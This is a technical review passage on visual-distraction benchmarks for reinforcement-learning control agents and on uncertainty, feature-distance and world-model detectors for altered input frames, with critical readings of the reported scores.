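Grigsby and Qi (2020) introduce the benchmark DeepMind Control Remastered in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*. Each scene has a "visual seed", a number that fixes the floor texture, the landscape photo in the background, the body's color, the camera and the lighting. They generated many random scenes for each body and set the camera and lighting limits to vary the pictures without hiding important information. They judged this from samples and did not prove that every state is still readable.

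One study trained agents on the original pictures of six tasks and tested them on 100 visual seeds, with three starting positions each. Under the full range of changes, the best of three methods at walking fell from a score of 919 to 28 on that task and from 935 to 103 at catching a ball. The agents lost the smallest share of their score at balancing a pole, where it still dropped by 74 to 78 percent.

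Grigsby and Qi then applied one kind of change at a time. The table shows results for agents trained with random cropping alone and for agents trained with cropping and color jitter, which randomly changes the colors of the training images.

| What changes | Ball in cup, cropping | Ball in cup, cropping and jitter | Walker, cropping | Walker, cropping and jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 935 | 956 | 919 | 925 |
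| Light | 919 | 955 | 830 | 905 |
| Camera | 873 | 890 | 518 | 460 |
| Body color | 261 | 928 | 551 | 853 |
| Floor texture | 147 | 949 | 31 | 535 |
| Background photo | 119 | 509 | 106 | 240 |
| Everything | 103 | 322 | 28 | 72 |

A new floor texture reduced the ball-catching agent's score to 147 points, and color jitter during training brought it back to 949. Jitter did not help the walking agent when the camera changed, since shuffling colors does not prepare an agent for a new viewpoint. Cropping shifts the picture slightly, which resembles a small camera move. When only the camera changed, the walking score of an agent trained to reconstruct its input images instead of with cropping fell from 644 to 146.

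### Random colors and video backgrounds

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the most widely used test of this kind, the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. Agents train on the plain suite and are tested in four altered settings. The two color settings randomize the colors of the background, the floor and the body. The easy video setting replaces only the sky with a natural video, and the hard one replaces the entire background, including the floor and the body's shadow.

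The table shows averages over five tasks (walking, standing, swinging up a pole, catching a ball and spinning an object) for three methods from 2020. CURL trains the network to recognize two crops of the same image as a match. PAD keeps adjusting its network after deployment, using the new images but no rewards. SODA is Hansen and Wang's own method. Two of the five video-hard results come from a later table in *Learning Robust Representations via Bidirectional Transition for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023).

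| Setting | CURL | PAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color easy | 705 | 808 | 891 |
| Color hard | 497 | 652 | 826 |
| Video easy | 526 | 660 | 810 |
| Video hard | 72 | 123 | 442 |

The hard video setting caused the largest losses by far. Hansen and Wang found that the older methods tended to rely on features such as shadows, which correlate with reward in training but may be absent later.

Removing the floor and the shadow might also have removed information the task requires, but later scores make this unlikely. In *Focus On What Matters* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024), a method called SMG scored 961 at standing with easy videos and 955 with hard ones. Its walking score fell the most, from 904 to 814. Enough information remained for a high score, so most of the earlier agents' losses came from what they had learned to rely on.

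Progress on the hard videos took several years. On the object-spinning task, CURL scored 27, PAD 56 and SODA 302. In 2023, Hu and colleagues reached 400 with a network that learned to predict both the next and the previous state. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, SGQN, a 2022 method, scored 710, and SMG scored 910. Their reruns of SODA gave 310, close to the original 302, so figures from different papers are roughly comparable for this task.

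### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that their method, ACO-MoE, had a higher average score than any of these methods on the five tasks Zhang and colleagues used. It averaged 797 on hard videos and 806 on hard colors, compared with 749 and 697 for SMG and 590 and 593 for SGQN. These averages are not comparable with SODA's in the table above, because the later papers replace the ball-catching task with cheetah running, on which even SMG scored only 303 with hard videos.

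ACO-MoE also had an advantage. It includes a network that repairs images before the agent receives them, and Fang and colleagues trained that network on pairs of clean and altered frames from this benchmark. The system as a whole had therefore trained on altered scenes, even though the agent itself had not. Its score of 797 is good evidence that the altered images contain enough information to do the task, but weaker evidence of how it would perform on a kind of change its designers had not thought of.

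*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) kept to clean images from the simulator and tested a wider range of changes. It used six control tasks and seven kinds of change, each at two strengths: body color, background color, video backgrounds, camera position, and the position, color and movement of the light. VIGOR builds on TD-MPC2, which plans its actions with a world model, meaning a learned model that predicts what will happen next. Across all these conditions, TD-MPC2 averaged 599, VIGOR averaged 778, and the strongest rival, SRM, averaged 752.

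TD-MPC2 kept a normalized score of about 0.32 under strong changes to the color of the background or the light, but only about 0.05 with hard video backgrounds. Park and colleagues attribute this to its planning. A distractor distorts the agent's internal description of the current image, and each further prediction starts from the distorted one, so errors accumulate. VIGOR was among the best methods for every kind of change except video backgrounds, where a method from 2024 did better at the hard level.

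*Dream to Generalize* (2025) reports that its world-model agent, Dr. G, beat earlier methods on hard videos by 152 percent across six tasks. But in Park and colleagues' comparison, Dr. G averaged 624, slightly more than TD-MPC2 and less than DreamerV3 (635), a general-purpose world-model agent without special protection against distractors. A method can do well on video backgrounds and poorly on the other changes, and a single benchmark score does not show which changes it handles well.

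Camera changes remain hard. Park and colleagues moved the camera's aim point by at most 0.15 units in each direction and found that unfamiliar camera rotations still caused trouble. VIGOR's scores were also much lower in Robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It averaged 132 under visual changes, compared with 40 for TD-MPC2, but most methods scored close to zero at the harder levels.

Recent papers still use the Distracting Control Suite, although not always in its original form. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) uses the easy level with all three distractors moving, and tests the agent on four videos it did not train on. *TaskSense* (2026) changes only the background, drawing a new frame at random at every step. Its agent matched DreamerV3 on the plain suite and did substantially better with the random backgrounds.

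*StarWM* (2026) uses the hard videos of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, playing each clip in sequence in one test and showing random frames in another. For the two-jointed arm, it pastes frames behind the arm pixel by pixel, because the camera for that task looks straight down and never shows the backdrop. Frame order also matters for novelty detection, because each frame is partly predictable from the previous one only when the clip plays in sequence.

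### How agents learn to ignore distractors

Data augmentation alters the training images at random, so the alterations carry no information about the reward and the network can learn to ignore them. Hansen and Wang's random overlay blends each image equally with an unrelated photo from a collection of 1.8 million. Training a policy directly on such images often makes learning unstable. Their method, SODA, therefore trains the policy on unaltered images. It separately trains the encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, to produce nearly the same numbers for the altered image as for the original. Overlay also helped with recolored scenes, although they look nothing like images blended with a photo.

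Grigsby and Qi measured this effect inside the network by drawing one state with hundreds of different floors and comparing the encoder's outputs. The outputs varied much less for an agent trained with random color filters than for one trained with cropping alone. The agent trained with color filters treats a new floor as nearly the same situation, which also affects any detector that measures distances between these outputs.

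SMG instead separates the body from its surroundings. One encoder describes the foreground and another the background, and the network learns a mask M that combines them into the full image as foreground × M + background × (1 − M). A penalty keeps the mask near a chosen size so that the foreground cannot cover the whole image. Another training term requires the agent's action to be predictable from two successive foreground descriptions, which ties the foreground to what the agent controls. The policy receives only the foreground description. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to do worse when many objects matter, such as pedestrians in a street, and leave moving cameras to future work.

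Fang and colleagues' repair network is close to a learned version of the function g, which turns a new picture back into the old one. The network estimates the clean image, cuts out the body and places it on a black background. On unaltered scenes, an agent trained on these cut-outs scored 769 and one trained on full images scored 767, so the agent did not need the background.

Another benchmark damages the image itself with rain, snow, haze, blur, noise, darkness or compression, and switches between these during an episode. The agent's average score fell from 769 to 562 without repair, but only to 730 with it. The cheetah's score fell from 749 to 13 without repair and recovered to 699 with it, so the damaged images still contained most of the information the task required.

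As with the binary masks in Atari, whether an alarm is needed depends on the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that inserts a peg into a box, in five scenes with new background colors and table textures. The SGQN agent scored 232 in the training scene, 194 and 198 in two of the new scenes, and below −50 in the other three. The SMG agent scored 237 in training and between 219 and 237 in all five new scenes. An operator would want an alarm in those three scenes with SGQN, but in none with SMG.

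### What the suites leave out for detection

These suites are designed to test robustness. They give a score per episode and don't label any frames as anomalous, so researchers who run novelty detectors on such scenes, or on control-suite images with added Gaussian noise, have to label the frames themselves.

When an agent trains on plain images, every altered frame is new to it. In the combined benchmarks of Stone and colleagues, distractors are present from the start of training, so a video behind the walker is normal and only an unfamiliar clip or a larger camera move is new. Most alterations begin with the first frame of an episode, so a researcher who wants to measure detection delay has to add a change partway through.

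Grigsby and Qi's benchmark suits detection especially well because it sets the visual style and the body's starting position with independent seeds. A researcher can therefore replay one sequence of actions and render the same states in both the original style and a new one. Any difference between the two sets of anomaly scores then comes from the change in style alone.

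## Do uncertainty and feature-distance detectors notice altered pixels?

Replaying the same states in two visual styles shows how style affects a detector's anomaly score. The detector can compute this score from the agent's own network, which already turns every image into numbers to choose an action. Uncertainty detectors estimate how much the network's output would vary if training had gone slightly differently. Feature-distance detectors measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from its representations of ordinary images.

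Both kinds of detector receive only the agent's input, so an edit that disappears when an Atari agent's frames are converted to grayscale cannot raise either score. Both also depend on the agent's network, so the scores may stay low while the agent loses if the network represents the player's recolored boxer in nearly the same way as the opponent.

### Spread as an anomaly score

An ensemble is a set of networks, such as DQNs, that start from different random weights and train on the same task. The anomaly score is the standard deviation of their estimates. Suppose five DQNs estimate the future reward for moving the paddle up in Pong. For a familiar frame, their estimates are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.06. For an altered version of the frame, the estimates are 1.0, 2.0, 0.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The mean is still 1.0, but the standard deviation rises to 0.71.

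Training pushes all five networks toward similar values on frames that come up often. On other frames, their different starting weights can lead to different estimates, but the estimates may still agree. Networks with the same design and training data may all rely on one feature, such as the brightness of the player's boxer, and then make the same mistake with little spread. The five networks can also differ widely in their estimates and still rank the actions in the same order.

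Monte Carlo Dropout gets several estimates from one network by leaving dropout on after training and passing the same frame through it several times, with a different random set of units switched off each time. DropConnect does the same with individual connections instead of whole units. Both need one training run, whereas an ensemble needs one per member.

### Corrupted frames in Pong

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents on ordinary Pong, ran them on versions with corrupted images, and tested these scores only on the versions where the agent failed. On Pong they compared DropConnect with an ensemble. They tried Dropout only on two pole-balancing tasks without images, and report that it was hard to find a dropout rate at which the agents could still learn.

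They used four kinds of corruption, each at five strengths:

- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel. Its standard deviation σ is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
- Impulse noise turns a random share of the pixels fully dark or fully bright. The share is 3, 6, 9, 17 or 27 percent.
- Motion blur smears the picture at a random angle of up to 45 degrees. Two numbers set its strength, a radius ρ of 10 to 20 pixels and a width σ of 3 to 15.
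- Pixelation shrinks the picture to a fraction f of its width and height and then enlarges it again. The fraction is 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 or 0.25. At 0.3, only 9 percent of the original number of pixels carries the picture.

The paper's main table of Pong results gives the best AUC from several trials. The means below come from the appendix, which lists the five trials behind each value.

| Corruption | Strength | DropConnect, best | DropConnect, mean | Ensemble, best | Ensemble, mean |
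|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | σ = 0.18 | 0.699 | 0.681 | 0.647 | 0.635 |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 0.26 | 0.749 | 0.744 | 0.735 | 0.731 |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 0.38 | 0.828 | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.825 |
| Impulse noise | 9 percent | 0.712 | 0.691 | 0.656 | 0.652 |
| Impulse noise | 17 percent | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| Impulse noise | 27 percent | 0.822 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.830 |
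| Motion blur | ρ = 15, σ = 8 | 0.707 | 0.695 | 0.910 | 0.897 |
| Motion blur | ρ = 15, σ = 12 | 0.682 | 0.668 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| Motion blur | ρ = 20, σ = 15 | 0.685 | 0.665 | 0.841 | 0.834 |
| Pixelation | f = 0.4 | 0.606 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Pixelation | f = 0.3 | 0.565 | 0.558 | 0.634 | 0.634 |

The ensemble's best AUC rises from 0.647 to 0.831 as Gaussian noise increases, but falls from 0.910 to 0.841 as blur increases and from 0.823 to 0.634 as pixelation increases. More damage to the pixels therefore does not always make a frame easier to detect, and an operator who used the score to measure severity would rank the blurred frames in the wrong order.

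A likely reason is that noise adds detail that was never in the training frames, while blur and pixelation remove detail. Pong has a plain background and a ball a few pixels across, so heavy smoothing could erase the ball and leave something close to an ordinary frame with no ball in play, for which all the networks learned similar values. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro do not test this explanation. If it is right, the ensemble is worst at detecting the corruptions that hide the most information, the ones for which an alarm would be most useful.

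The altered frames may also show different game situations. An agent that fails on corrupted images loses points and ends up in positions that the successful agent rarely reaches. If the altered frames come from the failing agent's games, some of the measured spread is due to those unusual positions.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro write that the ensemble beats DropConnect on every kind of corruption, but in their table DropConnect leads at moderate noise, by 0.052 at σ = 0.18 and by 0.056 at 9 percent impulse noise. The ensemble catches up only at the strongest noise. It is clearly ahead on blur and pixelation.

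Reporting the best trial instead of the mean raises the AUC by at most about 0.02 for Pong, but by much more elsewhere in the paper. With increased gravity in one of the pole-balancing tasks, DropConnect's best AUC was 0.992, but its five trials averaged 0.824 and went as low as 0.693.

Even so, the small variation on Pong is weak evidence that the ensemble is reliable. All five pixelation trials gave the same AUC at each setting, 0.823 at f = 0.4 and 0.634 at f = 0.3. Pixelation is the only one of the four corruptions with no random element, so the most likely explanation is that the trials reused one trained ensemble on the same frames and only the random part of each corruption varied. A newly trained ensemble might give quite different AUCs.

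An AUC of 0.647 is a poor basis for halting an agent. The table also omits the two mildest strengths of every corruption, which would be closest to a harmless visual change. None of the four corruptions resembles recoloring a car, which leaves its edges sharp and its position unchanged.

### Distance from familiar features

The feature-distance approach measures where a frame lies in the network's internal representation, regardless of how certain the network is. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applied it to PPO agents in six Atari games.

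The last layer of the policy network before the output turns each frame s into a list of 512 numbers, the feature vector f(s). The detector's designer lets the agent play normally and sorts the recorded frames by the action that the agent took. For each action c, the designer computes the mean feature vector μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Together these describe a Gaussian distribution, a cloud of points that is densest at its center. The anomaly score of a new frame is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cloud:

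M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in units of the cloud's own spread, so a given step counts for more in a direction where the features vary little. If each action's features form a Gaussian cloud and all clouds have the same shape, the best rule for guessing the action from the features has the same mathematical form as the network's output layer. This makes the Gaussian assumption plausible but does not prove that it holds for the network. Zhang, Sun and colleagues drop the assumption of a common shape and estimate a separate covariance for each action.

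In an example with two features instead of 512, the features average (0, 0) on ordinary frames where the agent moves up, with variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation. The squared distance of a point (x, y) from this distribution is x²/4 + y².

- Frame A has features (4, 1), so its squared distance is 16/4 + 1 = 5.
- Frame B has features (2, 2.5), so its squared distance is 4/4 + 6.25 = 7.25.

Frame B is more unusual than frame A, even though its straight-line distance from the center is smaller (3.2 against 4.1), because the second feature is rarely as far from the center as it is in B.

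The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which the squared distances follow when the points are Gaussian. With two features, the chance that an ordinary point exceeds a threshold t is e^(−t/2). Setting this to 5 percent gives t = −2 ln 0.05 = 5.99. Frame A passes and frame B triggers the alarm. With the 50 features that Zhang, Sun and colleagues keep, the corresponding threshold is about 67.5.

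If we add a second cloud for moving down, centered at (3, 4) with a variance of 1 in both features, frame B's squared distance from it is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. The detector takes the smaller of the two distances, so B no longer triggers an alarm, whichever action the agent takes. This is a serious gap for detecting visual changes. If an edit to a frame where the agent should move up makes its features resemble those of a typical "down" frame, it could ruin the agent's play and still produce a low score.

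Taking the minimum can also lower the false positive rate. The paper's proof states that the smallest distance follows the same chi-squared distribution as the distance to a single cloud, but this is not true in general, because adding clouds can only lower the minimum. If the clouds lie far apart, the rate stays close to 5 percent. If they partly overlap, some ordinary frames on the edge of one cloud fall inside another. With two round clouds of unit variance whose centers lie 3 units apart, about 3.6 percent of ordinary frames exceed 5.99. In theory, then, 5 percent is an upper limit, and the detector misses more altered frames than the formula suggests. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so the actual rate has to be measured.

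Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested a robust version that estimates each mean and covariance from only the most tightly clustered recorded frames, so that a few bad frames cannot distort the estimates. For both versions in the tests below, they first compressed the 512 features to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of directions kept, so directions with little ordinary variation also help reveal unusual frames.

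### Noise, tiny attacks and frames from other games

Half of the frames in each test were altered, so a detector that never raises an alarm is 50 percent accurate. The table shows accuracy with the threshold at the 95 percent level and only clean frames in the record. Each cell lists accuracy for the plain Mahalanobis distance, then for the robust version. The noise is Gaussian, with the standard deviation given first.

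| Agent's game | Weaker noise | Stronger noise | Frames from another game | Frames from another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.02: 51.6 / 63.2 | 0.04: 63.3 / 88.5 | Asterix: 50.4 / 90.6 | Space Invaders: 50.3 / 89.0 |
| Asterix | 0.15: 50.3 / 84.9 | 0.2: 58.5 / 94.9 | Breakout: 50.1 / 95.0 | Space Invaders: 49.4 / 46.4 |
| Space Invaders | 0.02: 50.9 / 72.9 | 0.04: 72.7 / 96.4 | Breakout: 51.1 / 80.5 | Asterix: 50.5 / 97.4 |
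| Enduro | 0.1: 50.5 / 86.7 | 0.2: 65.9 / 95.9 | Fishing Derby: 78.4 / 95.9 | Tutankham: 56.2 / 95.9 |
| Fishing Derby | 0.2: 50.4 / 90.1 | 0.3: 74.3 / 99.2 | Enduro: 50.0 / 94.5 | Tutankham: 50.4 / 62.0 |
| Tutankham | 0.04: 49.9 / 79.8 | 0.06: 49.7 / 93.2 | Enduro: 99.1 / 94.9 | Fishing Derby: 75.5 / 94.7 |

A frame from another game is a much more obvious change than a recolored car, but the plain detector still did no better than chance in eight of the twelve combinations, scoring between 49 and 52 percent. The robust version scored at least 80 percent in ten of the twelve. It failed on Space Invaders frames given to the Asterix agent, scoring 46.4 percent, which means it raised more alarms on ordinary frames than on foreign ones.

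Tiny changes chosen to mislead the agent gave the opposite result. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used the policy's own gradients to compute a perturbation that pushes the agent toward the action it least prefers. In Breakout, perturbations of size 0.001 raised the plain detector's accuracy to 88.3 percent. With random noise that had a standard deviation of 0.02, twenty times as large, its accuracy was 51.6 percent. The distance therefore depends on how far a change moves the network's features, which may have little to do with how different the picture looks to a person.

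The accuracy figures also give some indication of how often the detectors flagged ordinary frames. On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the share of altered frames flagged and the share of ordinary frames passed. In Enduro, the plain detector was 99.4 percent accurate on some of the misleading perturbations, so it cannot have flagged more than 1.2 percent of ordinary frames, although the threshold allowed for 5 percent. The appendix gives 99.3 percent for a threshold meant to allow 10 percent, which caps the false positive rate at 1.4 percent. The robust version scored 95.9 percent in five of the six Enduro tests. The simplest explanation for the repeated figure is that it caught every altered frame and wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the ordinary ones.

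At the thresholds used, the plain version probably flags too few frames and the robust version too many. The robust version computes its covariance from the most tightly grouped frames, which makes the estimated spread smaller and the distances of frames outside that group larger. Part of its advantage may come from this rather than from better separation of altered and ordinary frames. Comparing AUCs would settle the question because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

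The results also differ between the paper's tables for the same setting. On Tutankham frames for the Fishing Derby agent, the robust version scores 62.0 percent in the main table and 88.5 percent in the appendix. Contaminated records cause larger changes. When altered frames made up 1 percent of the record, the robust version's accuracy on Asterix frames in Breakout fell from 87.9 to 48.3 percent, although the method is designed to withstand contamination. The same contamination made almost no difference in Enduro.

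These results suggest a plausible way for the detector to miss black cars in Freeway. The PPO agent seems to have kept walking up the screen after the cars turned black. If the network gave frames with black cars much the same features as frames with an open road, the black-car frames would fall inside the cloud for moving up and their score would stay low. The Atari results don't show whether this happens, because neither of the 2021 papers tested a recoloring.

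### Tests on color and backgrounds since 2025

OOD-RL-Bench includes simple uncertainty and feature-distance detectors, but Mittag and colleagues ran them only on the eight numbers that describe the lander. The tests on images come from robotics, where several groups now use feature distance or ensemble spread to monitor robot policies.

The most direct of these is by Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They studied π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In simulation, they altered the images with Gaussian noise, blur, occlusion or a color shift that imitates a lighting change. Each alteration began a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through an episode. One of their comparison methods was a Mahalanobis detector.

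This detector had an AUC of 0.986 on tasks from which it had data and 0.859 on other tasks when it was scored at every step where the policy plans its next movements. The drop shows that the detector has difficulty with ordinary variety, since an unfamiliar task also shifts the features. When Bhardwaj and colleagues gave each episode its highest step score, the AUC fell to 0.775 on the familiar tasks and 0.719 on the others. With this scoring, one odd moment in a normal episode is enough to make the whole episode look altered.

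These figures are much better than the plain detector's accuracy in Atari. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because an AUC can be high even when a fixed threshold is badly placed. The features also differ. π0.5's vision component was trained on a huge and varied set of images before it learned to control a robot, so it may represent a color shift or a blur consistently. Training only on Breakout does nothing to encourage this. The AUCs pool all four alterations, so they do not show how well the detector handles color alone.

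Two other robot studies show that feature distances respond to changes that leave the task intact. In *SEVI* (2026), a real robot inserted a USB plug while the researchers added unfamiliar objects, rearranged the cables and altered the layout around the socket. The Mahalanobis distance in the features of the network that judges safety averaged about 1.2 in familiar scenes and was above 8.5 with the new objects or cables. But the researchers used the distance to confirm that the scenes were new, not as an alarm. Moved cables can also change the physical task, not only the picture.

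*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) comes closer to a pure recoloring. In its example, a robot puts a red block in a bowl, and the colors of the table and bowl change. The researchers ran a conformal martingale, a running score that grows when new inputs keep looking unlike earlier ones. It rose sharply even after a mild color change, both on the raw images and on the features of a normally trained network. But in the final test, with a much stronger color change, the network that locates the red block worked as before, so an alarm based on the features would have been false for that part of the task.

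Ensemble spread raised fewer alarms in cases the policy could handle. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) studied policies that start from random numbers and move them step by step toward a planned arm movement. They fine-tuned a policy twice on the same data in different orders to get two copies. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the two copies' steps, weighted by s/(1 − s), where s is the completed fraction of the process. The weight is 1 halfway through and 9 at nine tenths, so differences near the final movement count most.

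The score was tested as a predictor of task failure, not novelty, in simulated scenes with changes such as new camera viewpoints and object layouts, and on a real robot with unfamiliar objects in the background. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on failures and on successes) averaged 72 percent across all tests, 8 points above the best alternative. The ensemble raised no alarm in 81 percent of successful runs, compared with 58 and 54 percent for two detectors that measured only how unusual the observations were. A score based on the variety of one policy's actions reached a balanced accuracy of only 61 percent, perhaps because they can vary between two equally good movements in a familiar scene.

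Römer and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weights of the first copy instead of training a second, a method that resembles DropConnect. On the real robot, accuracy fell from 73 to 68 percent. Using four copies raised it to 78 percent, but each decision took about two and a half times as long as with the policy alone.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* measured spread differently, by shifting each image slightly in several random ways and taking the variance of the robot's resulting actions. When a black rectangle covered part of the image, this variance was no better than chance at picking out the steps just before a failure (AUC 0.496). Every step in that comparison came from an episode with the rectangle, so the result does not show whether the rectangle raised the variance.

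The same experiment included a color shift, which rescaled the red, green and blue channels. The robot did not fail in any of the 100 episodes with shifted colors. That count is questionable, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. Because there were no failures, the researchers could not compute an AUC for predicting failure, even though the images in all 100 episodes were altered.

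## Do world-model detectors notice altered pixels?

A detector can also compare the image an agent receives with the one a world model predicted from the agent's history and actions. Zollicoffer and colleagues published the final version of such a detector at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Their tests include the black cars in Freeway.

### How DreamerV2 predicts a frame

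The detector takes its numbers from the world model of DreamerV2, an agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*. DreamerV2 learns the world model from recorded play and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. At each step t, the model works with three quantities:

- x_t is the current image.
- h_t is the history, a list of numbers that summarizes everything before the current image. A recurrent network, which reuses its own earlier output, computes it from the previous history, code and action.
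- z_t is the code, a compact description of the current situation. It consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each.

The model computes two probability distributions over the code. The posterior, p(z_t | h_t, x_t), uses both the history and the image, while the prior, p(z_t | h_t), uses only the history. In Freeway, earlier frames show where the cars are and how fast they move, so a good prior already predicts their positions correctly and the posterior differs little from it.

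During training, the model learns to reconstruct the image and predict the reward from the history and the code, and to match the prior and the posterior to each other. Hafner and colleagues put 80 percent of the weight of the matching goal on moving the prior and 20 percent on moving the posterior, because pulling the posterior toward a badly trained prior would make the codes worse.

The code mainly describes the picture. Hafner and colleagues removed one learning signal at a time and compared average scores over 55 games, on a scale where 1 is the human world record. The full agent scored 0.25, compared with 0.24 without the signal from predicting rewards and 0.01 without the signal from reconstructing images. Such a model is therefore likely to encode how dark the cars in Freeway are, although the game's reward doesn't depend on it.

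Very small objects are an exception. In Video Pinball, the ball takes up a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the agent did poorly for this reason, since getting the ball wrong adds very little to the model's image reconstruction error. A detector might therefore miss a recolored ball, even though the game depends on it.

DreamerV2 receives grayscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. Black cars therefore reach it only as darker patches.

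### Surprise as a number

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same codes z, it is

KL[P‖Q] = Σ P(z) log(P(z) / Q(z)),

where the sum runs over all codes. It is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a code has only two values, "car ahead" and "no car ahead", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after seeing the image. If it had predicted 0.8 and 0.2 from the history alone, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If it had predicted 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. The divergence also depends on which probabilities come from the image and which from the history. It is 0.51 when (0.5, 0.5) comes from the image and (0.9, 0.1) from the history, and 0.37 when they are swapped.

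Zollicoffer and colleagues define surprise as the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t)‖p(z_t | h_t)]. It is large when the image greatly changes the model's estimate of the situation.

The simplest alarm, a fixed threshold on surprise, can fail because ordinary moments can be hard to predict too. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tested a related score. They had DreamerV3, the successor of DreamerV2, predict 16 steps ahead and averaged the error. In one task, a simulated robot arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. The error peaked at about 1.5 during the normal pickup and settled at about 0.4 once the ball was in place. When they tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint, the error rose to about 1.0. A threshold low enough to catch this fault, such as 0.8, would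 also raise an alarm during every normal pickup.

### The KL bound, term by term

Zollicoffer and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a quantity that the same network computes for every frame. Their detector raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

KL[p(z | h, x)‖p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x)‖p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x)‖p(z | h₀, x)]

Here h₀ is a list of zeros in place of the history. All three terms measure a distance from the posterior, the model's best-informed estimate:

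- The term on the left is the surprise, the distance to the estimate from the history alone.
- The first term on the right is the distance to an estimate from no information at all. Call it the no-information term.
- The last term is the distance to the estimate from the image alone. Call it the image-only term.

The right side therefore measures how much closer the model gets to its best estimate with the image alone than with no information. For an ordinary frame, the surprise might be 0.5, the no-information term 6 and the image-only term 2. The surprise is well below the bound of 6 − 2 = 4, so the detector raises no alarm. After a change, the surprise might be 5, the no-information term 7 and the image-only term 5.5. The surprise now exceeds the bound of 1.5, so the detector raises an alarm. The surprise rose, and the bound fell because the image alone helped the model less. Both changes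 make an alarm more likely.

If the image-only term is larger than the no-information term, the bound is negative. Surprise is never negative, so the detector always raises an alarm. Moving the image-only term to the left shows that the inequality requires the loss from removing the image plus the loss from removing the history to be no greater than the loss from removing both.

The designer doesn't have to tune a number, which would take examples of novelties that nobody has anticipated.

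Bayes' rule shows what the inequality tests in an ideal case. Suppose the model's probabilities are exact, the zeros are equivalent to having no history, and the history and the image are related only through the code. Then the right side minus the left side equals log(p(x | h) / p(x)), and the detector raises an alarm exactly when the image is less probable given the history than without it. For example, when a chicken jumps from one lane to another, the image is ordinary on its own but improbable given the previous frames. A frame with black cars has almost zero probability with or without the history, so whether it triggers an alarm depends instead on how the trained networks respond to an input unlike any they trained on.

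Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the bound as a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee. Their derivation assumes that training has reduced surprise to zero and that the model's distributions are correct. But surprise can't be zero in a game with random events, because the history doesn't determine the next frame. They also point out that the KL divergence is not a true distance, because it can break the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route). The bound can therefore fail in an unchanged environment. Using a true distance would not fix this, because the triangle inequality limits how large the no-information term can be, while the bound needs that term to be large enough.

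The bound also depends on training. Early in training, it lies below the surprise, and the detector flags everything as new. As the model learns to use its history, surprise falls and the bound rises above it. In the unchanged Atari games, the average bound stayed above the average surprise.

### Two methods for comparison

The paper compares the KL bound with PP-Mare, a pixel reconstruction method. PP-Mare uses DreamerV2 to generate one image from the prior's code and one from the posterior's code, then takes the average absolute difference between their pixels. It raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold λ. Zollicoffer and colleagues tuned λ for each environment, and the best values ranged from 0.5 to 7. Every pixel counts equally in the average, and a 4-pixel ball that disappears from a 64 by 64 image changes only 0.1 percent of the pixels.

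The other method is RIQN, a recurrent implicit quantile network that Danesh and Fern developed. It uses earlier observations, but not the agent's actions, to predict a probability distribution for each number in the next observation. In their setup, five trained copies each draw eight predictions, and the anomaly score is the average absolute difference between these 40 predictions and the actual values.

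RIQN turns its scores into an alarm with a cumulative sum, a method from 1954. At each step, the detector adds the latest rise in the score to a running total and subtracts a constant called the drift, which keeps small fluctuations from adding up to an alarm. It resets the total to zero if it becomes negative and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Danesh and Fern used a drift of 0.0018 and a threshold of 0.01. With these values, if the score climbs by 0.004 at every step, the total grows by 0.0022 per step and passes the threshold at the fifth.

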